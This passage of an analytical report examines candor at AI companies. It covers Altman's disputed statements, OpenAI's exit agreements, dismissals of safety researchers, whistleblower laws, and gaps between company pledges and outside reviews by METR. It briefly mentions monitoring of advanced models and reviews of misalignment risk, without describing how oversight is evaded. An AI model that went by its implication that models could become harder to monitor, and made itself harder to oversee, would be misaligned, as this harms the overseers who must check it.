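Altman gave Farrow and Marantz a fuller explanation, saying that he had been "too much of a conflict avoider," especially early in his career. This fits one of Murati's main complaints, that he said opposite things to different people. A manager who dislikes arguments may agree with two executives who disagree with each other, without planning to deceive either, but both executives would still make decisions based on something untrue.

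Conflict avoidance may also explain the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Telling Murati that the lawyers had already decided would have spared Altman a debate with her about whether to hold the review. But this possible motive does not settle whether he knew that the lawyers had not made that decision.

Sue Yoon, a former director, told Farrow and Marantz that Altman was not a "Machiavellian villain" but was too caught up in his own beliefs to notice when they departed from reality. If she is right, he resembles the sincere but mistaken leaders in Bénabou's model more than the deceptive manager in Fleming and Zyglidopoulos's theory. Staff and directors might still find it as hard to rely on him as on someone who deceived them.

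Altman says he does not remember some of the most damaging exchanges. On a call after the firing, the directors pressed him to admit to a pattern of deception. People on the call told Farrow and Marantz that he replied, "I can't change my personality." Altman said he did not recall saying this, but might have meant that he tries to be a unifying force. One director took the remark as an admission that he lies and would not stop. Without a recording, outsiders have little basis for choosing between these readings.

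Murati's testimony damages Altman, but it also limits what critics can claim. She said her criticism was "completely management related," and she wanted him to remain chief executive. She did not testify that he had put an unsafe model on the market. Although she supported his return, she later told Farrow and Marantz that everything she had shared with the board was accurate. She also testified that problems persisted after he came back, including his habit of telling people what they wanted to hear.

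Sutskever, too, regretted his part in the firing but did not withdraw the memo. He said he signed the letter supporting Altman's reinstatement to keep the company from being destroyed, which is consistent with believing that Altman was dishonest.

### How well OpenAI fits the five links

The evidence is strongest for the first link, in which a leader deceives someone. Murati testified that Altman told her something false, and Kwon's message supports her account. The evidence about the GPT-4 features is weaker, but it also suggests that Altman told the directors something untrue. His intent is disputed in both cases.

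These concerned safety reviews of OpenAI's most advanced models, so they were not the small beginnings the claim describes. Some former employees of Loopt, Altman's first company, told Farrow and Marantz that he exaggerated even about trivial things. One remembered him boasting that he was a Ping-Pong champion and then playing badly. Altman said he had probably been joking. Reporters could probably find similar stories about many executives after years of controversy, including honest ones.

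The second link, in which nobody corrects the deception, fits only partly. Toner checked the claim about GPT-4's features, Murati sent GPT-4 Turbo through review, and the directors eventually fired Altman, the most severe penalty they could impose. But they acted about eleven months after the December 2022 meeting, and Altman had his job back within a week. Employees who knew why he had been fired could reasonably have concluded that a chief executive could keep his job after such accusations, while the directors who made them would lose their seats.

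Directors who scrutinized OpenAI closely may already have risked losing their seats. Toner testified that in April 2023 Altman proposed that D'Angelo leave the board because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company used models from both OpenAI and its competitors, but the standard the board had agreed on allowed this. Toner thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove D'Angelo because he had begun overseeing OpenAI more actively. However, Brockman said at the time that D'Angelo's dual role as director and customer was causing communication problems.

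The main evidence for the third link, in which colleagues copy the behavior, is one passage of McCauley's deposition. She said that people at OpenAI "were copying that behavior" and described "a culture of lying," which is what the claim predicts. But she added that others had reported this to her, and in the passages that became public she did not name anyone who had copied Altman. Toner's complaint that Murati concealed her role from her team could reflect caution as easily as imitation. The disputes over safety reviews also did not clearly become more serious between 2022 and 2023, as they should have if deception was growing.

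Much of the evidence is against the fourth link, in which staff filter what they report. An employee told McCauley about India without being asked. Kwon contradicted Altman in writing. Farrow and Marantz report that Jan Leike, who worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, emailed directors after GPT-4's release to warn that OpenAI was putting products and revenue ahead of safety. Distrust of Altman seems to have made some people more willing to go around him.

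Sutskever's long wait fits the theory of silence better. Under the calculation described earlier, employees keep quiet if a report is unlikely to change the decision. Sutskever saw little chance of success while most directors were friendly with Altman. He acted after the board's membership changed, though his opinion of Altman apparently hadn't changed. Someone that senior had less to fear than most employees, so others may have waited longer or never spoken. The fit is imperfect, however, because he was withholding a judgment about his boss rather than a test result.

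His memo also had a section on "subtle retaliation" against Murati for her feedback to Altman. He had not spoken to Diane Yoon, who had attended meetings between Murati and Altman, so this remains an allegation based mainly on Murati's account. The exit agreements that became public in 2024 and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026 are more direct evidence about the consequences of speaking up.

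The fifth link is that decision-makers approve something they would otherwise have stopped or changed. The directors lacked information about the Indian release and ChatGPT's launch, but nobody has shown that they would have blocked either, and Campbell considered the Indian release low-risk. A false statement came closest to removing a safety check in the case of GPT-4 Turbo, but the model went through the review because Murati asked Kwon a question.

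## Exit agreements, dismissals and legal protection at AI developers

Former employees can usually criticize a company more freely than current ones, because it can no longer fire or demote them. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees sign away much of that freedom or risk losing equity they had already earned.

### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

That month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement had a non-disparagement clause, which forbade departing employees to criticize the company for the rest of their lives. They were also forbidden to mention that the agreement existed. Termination papers that Vox later obtained required them to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. Vox reported that OpenAI gave some employees only seven days to sign, and warned one who hesitated that refusing could affect their equity.

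OpenAI could also pressure former employees without canceling their equity. Because the company was privately owned, they could normally sell their equity only when OpenAI arranged a sale, and its documents allowed it to exclude them from the sale.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and resigned in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. He said the equity he expected to lose made up at least 85 percent of his family's net worth.

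Employees lose their unvested shares when they leave, so those shares give them no reason to stay silent afterward. OpenAI's terms also put vested equity at risk, so former employees had a financial reason to stay silent for life. In May 2024, *OpenAI Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reprinted a list of safety researchers who had left OpenAI in the previous six months. Because the agreements were secret, readers could not tell whether those who stayed silent had no complaints or had promised not to voice them.

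### What Altman said he knew

On 18 May 2024 Altman posted that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign an exit agreement. He said the provision that allowed this should never have been in any document. "i did not know this was happening and i should have," he wrote.

Four days later Vox published documents that senior executives had signed. Altman had signed the April 2023 incorporation papers of the company that held employees' equity, and those papers gave OpenAI broad power to cancel that equity or block its sale. Jason Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the head of personnel, had signed termination papers containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap had signed a non-disparagement agreement. Kwon said that OpenAI's team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and that he was to blame for how long it had gone on.

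Altman's signature proves that he approved the papers, but not that he read every passage, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared. If he knew what they said, his public denial was false. Otherwise, people who worked for him had known for about a month about a serious problem with how OpenAI treated its staff, and either had not told him or had not made it clear. No court has ruled on what he knew.

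On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not. It released them from their non-disparagement obligations, unless the company had also promised not to disparage them, and removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission about OpenAI's agreements with staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and to waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

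### Anthropic's agreements and the call for a right to warn

In July 2024 Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that his company, too, had routinely included non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity, had begun removing them in June, and would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

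McCandlish's post is evidence that such terms can spread without anyone planning to hide anything, since many companies include them in severance agreements by default. But Anthropic began removing them only after the outcry over OpenAI, and former employees who had signed may have kept quiet until then, whatever Anthropic's leaders intended.

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* reprints it in full. South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* notes that the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies. They also argued that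 ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they focus on illegal conduct, and governments did not yet regulate many of the risks.

The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested equity;
- to let staff report such concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise;
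- to support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, because one employee could decide that the other channels had failed and then publish details that a competitor or a hostile government could use. But without it, a company could keep a danger secret by ignoring every internal report. OpenAI responded that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline.

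### Leopold Aschenbrenner

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever. Silicon UK's *OpenAI fires researchers* reports that the firings followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear at the time what the two had allegedly leaked.

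Aschenbrenner gave his account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June, and *OpenAI #8* (Mowshowitz, 2024) summarizes it. He had refused to sign the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. He had also written a memo criticizing OpenAI's protection against espionage. After a serious security incident, he shared the memo with some of the directors, and human resources gave him a warning. He said that when OpenAI later fired him, it told him the memo was the reason he was being fired rather than warned again.

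OpenAI's official reason was that he had sent a different document, a set of ideas about preparing for advanced AI, to three outside researchers for comment. The company considered part of it confidential. He said he had checked it for sensitive material and that sharing drafts this way was normal at OpenAI. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure and that the company disagreed with many of his later claims.

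Aschenbrenner and OpenAI agree that he shared a document outside the company, but disagree about whether it contained secrets and whether OpenAI would have fired him for sharing it if he had never written the memo. Mowshowitz cautioned that Aschenbrenner had told only one side of the story.

### Robert Gruendel and Figure AI

Robert Gruendel was head of product safety at Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. In November 2025 he sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had fired him for his safety warnings. CNBC reported his claims that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also said that Figure had gutted a safety plan after showing it to investors who then funded the company.

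Gruendel says that Figure fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct written complaints, and told him the reason was a change in business direction. Figure says that it fired him for poor performance and that his allegations are false. Both accounts are claims made in a lawsuit, not court findings.

If Gruendel's account of the safety plan is accurate, Figure deceived its investors and then fired the person who objected. This would resemble what happened at Theranos, where the objectors also spoke up because of what they had discovered. But the timing can't show whether Figure retaliated. An engineer whose managers are already unhappy with him may complain more forcefully as the relationship breaks down, and managers who want to remove a critic may start to record faults they used to overlook.

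Sometimes the employer's stated reason for a dismissal is unrelated to information or performance. In early 2026 OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT. Landymore, in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*, reports that OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male employee on the basis of sex, which she denies.

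### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all of whom worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had taken part in OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Two safety organizations, METR and Redwood Research, also examined the attack. In September, a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reports that OpenAI might have limited this outside inquiry.

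The three gave their accounts on X a week after the news broke. The table draws on Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026), NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which summarizes other outlets' reporting.

| Person and role | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
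|---|---|---|
| Korbak, technical contact for METR | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni, who worked on keeping AI systems open to monitoring | He spoke too much to outside safety organizations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared OpenAI's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
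| Wang, program manager on the safety team | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and she had asked for its removal; she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes |

OpenAI publicly gave the same explanation for firing all three researchers. It first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." On 9 October it added that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." OpenAI told NPR that each researcher had broken its policies more than once.

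OpenAI also released a memo it had circulated among staff the day before the three went public. In it, a research leader whom OpenAI did not name praised the three's contributions to safety and denied retaliation, writing, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies the three had broken or how it protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Bot Mutiny.

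Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote in a letter to the company's safety committees that communications about their firing had made former colleagues "afraid to speak." They denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's newest models might be harder to monitor. They also said the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work was under way, and that Korbak believed he was following them.

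They feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside evaluators less access. In November OpenAI announced closer arrangements with four evaluators, so it did not abandon outside scrutiny. But it restricts whom those evaluators can talk to, which seriously limits that scrutiny if employees are already nervous.

### What has emerged since

Later in October, news reports gave more detail about OpenAI's suspicions. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI believed the three had leaked model designs to an outside expert through the messaging app Signal. Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) says that OpenAI reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then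 a researcher at Redwood. The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about the firings. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, why this was grounds for dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They also asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer.

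The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers" but had not investigated the matter themselves. Their letter is therefore evidence of political pressure on OpenAI, not of what happened.

### Why even a justified dismissal can silence people

Colleagues know that OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety and dealt with outsiders, but they can't see the evidence against the three. They therefore have to guess whether the company would also fire someone who had followed the rules.

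The earlier calculation can show how much this guess matters. With its original numbers, an employee speaks up because the expected benefit of 30 exceeds the expected loss of 20, which is a 0.1 chance of retaliation (r) times a loss of 200.

Now suppose her company fires a colleague who had raised concerns. If the firing was justified, she still puts her own risk at 0.1. If it was retaliation, she puts it at 0.3. Let p be the probability, in her view, that it was retaliation. Then

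r = 0.1(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.1 + 0.2p

She stops reporting when r exceeds 0.15, which happens when p is above one in four. An honest employer can therefore miss out on her warning even if she thinks the employer is probably innocent.

The company could lower p by explaining exactly which rule the colleague broke. It sometimes has good reasons not to, since describing leaked information can spread it further and a public accusation can lead to a defamation suit. Without an explanation, though, careful employees may avoid anything that resembles what the fired colleague did. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR but didn't tell him what he had done wrong. A colleague who hears this can't learn a safer way to talk to METR and may decide not to talk to it at all.

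Leaving leaks unpunished can damage reporting too. If managers expect secrets to get out, they will probably show test results to fewer people, so fewer people will be able to notice a problem. OpenAI had reason to worry about security. In the same month, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

The firings may also have affected some kinds of reporting more than others. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their contact with outsiders, so colleagues might become wary of evaluators but stay frank with their own managers. At least some employees were still passing on bad news before the firings. Casar's letter cites a New York Times report that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Constantin reports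 that executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time, and they did not act on the warning.

The claim that people at OpenAI have become afraid comes from three former employees with a grievance against the company. They probably still had friends there, so they may well be right, but nobody has published a survey of staff before and after the firings. Wang also wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next, and this warning may itself make colleagues who believe it quieter.

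### Why outsiders cannot tell who is right

The two accounts overlap more than the public argument suggests. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluation group, which implies that the sharing was part of it. Korbak says he lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. Both statements could be true if OpenAI treated communication that Korbak considered ordinary work as a breach of its policies. They disagree about what the rules allowed during the investigation. According to the three, the company was still writing the rules for that investigation at the time.

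The use of disappearing messages is consistent with either side's account. Someone leaking model designs would want to leave no trace, but many people turn on the same setting for privacy, and Sutskever sent his memo to the board in a disappearing form because he feared a leak. OpenAI had allowed researchers from Redwood to examine internal records of the attack, so an employee could have had a legitimate reason to talk to someone there, though that permission would not necessarily have covered the designs of new models. If the messages are gone, OpenAI and the three may both be unable to prove whether they contained secrets.

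According to Bot Mutiny, CNBC reported that all three had posted on X in September about safety or the need to slow AI development. The posts would be stronger evidence of retaliation if such views were rare. But in July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for a slowdown, NPR reports, so OpenAI probably had many other employees it could have punished for that opinion.

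A comparison with other employees would help more. OpenAI's explanation would look like a pretext if it tolerated similar messages or email access from people who had not raised safety concerns, and would be more believable if it had fired them for the same thing. OpenAI has the personnel records, and a court or an independent investigator could examine them without publishing any secrets.

### What the law protects

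*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended clear protection for whistleblowers because they can reveal more than developers choose to disclose. The governor had requested the report, and three months after it came out he signed SB 53, the first of the laws below.

| Rule | Whom it protects | Which concerns count | Where they may report |
|---|---|---|---|
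| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of advanced AI developers who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| New York's general whistleblower law, alongside the RAISE Act | Current and former employees, and many contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body |
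| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive, together since August 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Violations of the AI Act | The company, public authorities or, under certain conditions, the public |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress in May 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology | A superior or a colleague able to act, federal agencies, or Congress |

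SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a risk that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The largest of them must run an anonymous reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform officers and directors every quarter.

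SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. An employee only has to show that a protected report contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the employee anyway. This helps when both a warning and a genuine breach may have contributed to the dismissal.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. An early draft protected whistleblowers, but legislators removed those protections, so employees have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Act may still help them indirectly, because once it is in force, an employee who reports that a company hid a serious incident will be reporting a violation of law and won't need to prove a danger to the public.

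The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a failure to do so can be a violation that employees may report. The European Commission's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports since November 2025. The EU's Whistleblower Directive also allows people to go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. An employee in San Francisco could struggle to use this protection, because courts in EU countries enforce it.

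### Whether these laws would have covered the cases

None of the AI-specific rules existed when OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. The proposed federal law would fit his memo best, because it specifically covers concerns about weak protection against espionage. SB 53 might also protect a similar memo today if the author's job included managing serious risks and the danger was large enough. Neither would protect someone for sending a document to three outside researchers. A court would have to decide whether OpenAI fired him over the memo or the document shared with researchers.

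SB 53 would probably not help Gruendel. A robot fracturing one worker's skull falls far short of injuring more than 50 people in one incident, and Figure may not train models large enough for the law to apply. He relies on California's older protections for employees who report illegal or unsafe practices. The proposed federal law could also cover him, since it includes dangers to public safety without requiring a catastrophe.

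None of these laws lists private evaluators such as METR among those to whom employees may safely report, a gap that the firings of Korbak and Balesni exposed. The EU directive might protect a disclosure to an evaluator as a last resort. *A Right to Warn* had proposed letting employees report to such a body, an independent organization with relevant expertise. AI companies are now giving these organizations a larger role in oversight, but employees still need the company's permission to talk to them.

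If Korbak only helped METR, he would have little chance under SB 53. He would have a better case if he had also warned his superiors about a catastrophic risk and could show that this contributed to his dismissal. According to their letter, Balesni coordinated his work with directors and executives, who are more likely to count as proper recipients of a report. But he would still need to have told them about a danger or violation that the law covers. Wang has a weaker case. As a program manager, she may not have been responsible for assessing or managing serious risks, and neither reading an executive's email nor posting a call for a slowdown on X counts as a report.

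These laws would have limited OpenAI's exit agreements without banning them. SB 53 forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting serious concerns to the authorities. It does not stop a company from paying departing employees to keep their criticism from the press, even though much of what outsiders know about AI companies comes from former staff.

### What companies promise

Companies can give employees more protection than the law requires. In October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which forbids retaliation and offers an anonymous hotline. In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute noted that, of the seven AI companies it assessed, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy.

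*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the promises twelve companies make in their published frameworks for managing severe risks. One of the 65 criteria is speak-up culture, meaning whether staff can report problems safely.

Anthropic and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored highest, at 90 percent. Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of its framework to its Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the framework. It also promised protection from retaliation and a way to take complaints about that officer to the directors. It was the only company to promise not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. G42 offered anonymous reporting and said it would deal with reports promptly.

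Microsoft and xAI each scored 75 percent. Microsoft offered anonymity and protection from retaliation. xAI promised to protect whistleblowers, including those who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI scored 25 percent because its framework mentions a whistleblower policy without promising not to retaliate. Most of the others scored 10 percent or less. (Stelling and colleagues say that eight of the twelve did, but with five companies above that level there can be at most seven.)

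OpenAI scored low partly because its ban on retaliation is in a separate policy. The scores also measure only written commitments, which companies can break or rewrite. xAI and Google DeepMind both weakened other parts of their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

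A promise not to retaliate also does little to settle disputes like those at OpenAI and Figure AI, because both companies deny retaliating. The employee and the company disagree about the reason for the dismissal, and the company decides first. An employee who doubts that decision needs someone independent to review the evidence. A lawsuit can provide that review, but it may take years, which is too long for colleagues deciding whether to report a problem before the next launch.

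## Company statements compared with outside reviews and later events

AI companies make public statements about much more than retaliation, and outsiders can sometimes check them against test records, later conduct or the accounts of people who were there. When the words and the record don't match, critics often call it lying. But a mismatch can arise in four ways, and some are worse failures of candor than others:

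- A false statement is untrue when the speaker makes it. It is a lie only if the speaker knows that.
- A broken promise is a commitment that a company does not keep, although it may have meant to.
- An openly changed policy is a commitment that a company withdraws in public before acting against it.
- An omission leaves out something the audience needs for a decision, even if everything in the statement is true.

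The disputed claim that OpenAI's lawyers had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from a safety review belongs with the false statements. Four other cases are harder to classify.

| Case | Closest category | Could the public tell at the time? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge of computing power | Broken promise, if people close to the team are right | No |
| Google's 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Omission, and arguably a broken promise | Yes, because a document was visibly missing |
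| Anthropic's 2026 withdrawal of its commitments to pause | Openly changed policy | Yes |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | Omission | Not until METR reviewed the report |

### OpenAI's pledge to its superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. This computing power, which researchers need to run experiments, was potentially worth more than a billion dollars. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, later called the pledge "a pretty effective retention tool."

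Four people who worked on or closely with OpenAI's Superalignment team told reporters that the team received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. The company dissolved the team in May 2024.

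The 20 percent was a share of the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, while the 1 to 2 percent was a share of what it had later. If OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023, it owed the team 20 units, however much it bought afterward. If it had 300 units by the following spring, 2 percent would be 6 units, less than a third of what it had promised. OpenAI's compute would have had to grow tenfold in under a year for 2 percent to equal 20 units. The company might have planned to deliver most of the compute later in the four years, but it closed the team after ten months.

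If the four people are right, OpenAI broke its promise. Whether the announcement was also false depends on what its leaders expected in July 2023. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. If executives knew that when they announced the commitment, they misled researchers who joined or stayed because of it. If Murati was speaking with hindsight, the executives may have been sincerely overconfident, as Schrand and Zechman think many executives are before they start to misreport.

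### Google's missing model card

On 25 March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card, the developer's description of a model's tests and limitations. Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish reports on significant new public releases, and it made further transparency commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental. She said the company had already tested the model's safety and would publish a model card when the model became generally available. Google published a short card 22 days after the release, and outside experts complained that it lacked important details. That August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them.

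Google gave a consistent explanation and did not claim that the card existed. Whether it broke a promise depends on whether an "experimental" model that the public can use counts as a public release. Users faced the same risks whatever Google called the model, and for three weeks they lacked information that Google said it already had.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while less careful ones continued.

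Anthropic published the change and its reasons, so anyone who read the new policy knew not to rely on the old promise. OpenAI made no such announcement when it gave the superalignment team less than it had pledged. But Anthropic's 2026 announcement did not help people who had already acted on the promise, such as researchers who took jobs there because of it. Competition was already an obvious problem in 2023, and a commitment that lapses once competition makes it hard to keep offers less assurance than it seems to.

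In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says further changes of this kind are likely. If a model technically crosses a company's risk threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects companies to act cautiously when a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold. He would prefer them to honor thresholds even when they think a case should not count. NASA's managers also had reasons for each waiver that seemed sensible to them at the time.

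### What Anthropic said about its own speed

Anthropic's policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. A company with such AI might develop dangerous AI abilities faster than it or any government could prepare for them.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been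 more informative than "less than two."

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

Anthropic's public statement that the speedup was less than 2 was consistent with its central estimate of 1.97. It was still misleading, because a reader could have taken it to mean a speedup of 1.3 or 1.5. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, who follows the subject closely, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Anthropic also left out its own admission that the true figure might exceed 2, which mattered to anyone deciding how urgently to act. Nobody has shown, however, that the company chose the wording to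 mislead.

On the same day, METR published a separate estimate that is easily confused with this criticism. It concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If the rate of progress doubled and AI supplied 80 percent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times its old level, which is less than double. The October estimate therefore doesn't prove that the August sentence was false. What Anthropic wrote in the private version is stronger evidence against the August report.

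On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR's Ajeya Cotra had already written that, on her reading, Anthropic had crossed it.

In May, METR (2026) had also reported a small false statement in Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic's evidence did not establish this, partly because the survey was so small. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report. The miscount looks like an ordinary mistake, and an outsider caught it, so it does not support the claim about tolerated deception, which requires false statements to go uncorrected.

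### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details were confidential and might help competitors move faster. The removed material includes estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks that might slow the research. As a result, METR wrote, readers have to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal."

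Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic did not immediately comment when the Associated Press asked about METR's findings. Sam McCandlish, the company's co-founder and responsible scaling officer, later wrote on X that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's report harder to check, but said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster.

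This is a reasonable concern for a company whose chief executive had just asked the industry to slow down. But the same details are commercially valuable to Anthropic, and outsiders can't tell which redactions it would have made for safety alone. Unlike the August report, METR's assessment stated that something was missing and roughly what it was, so readers could allow for it. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought it was worth accepting them to get the report. He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let lawmakers see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

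Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached any conclusion on the subject. A breakdown of this kind would settle the argument over OpenAI's pledge, but outsiders cannot verify one at either company.

### What outside evaluators can see

The companies decide what evaluators may see and, to varying degrees, publish. Anthropic's arrangements with METR changed considerably in the autumn of 2026. METR (2026) gives the terms of its pre-release check on Claude Mythos 5.1. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a later, more limited review.

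| Subject and date of METR's report | What METR worked from | What Anthropic could do to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with one employee, and ten business days of access to the model | Edit it, with METR approving the final version |
| Misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part; it redacted nothing |
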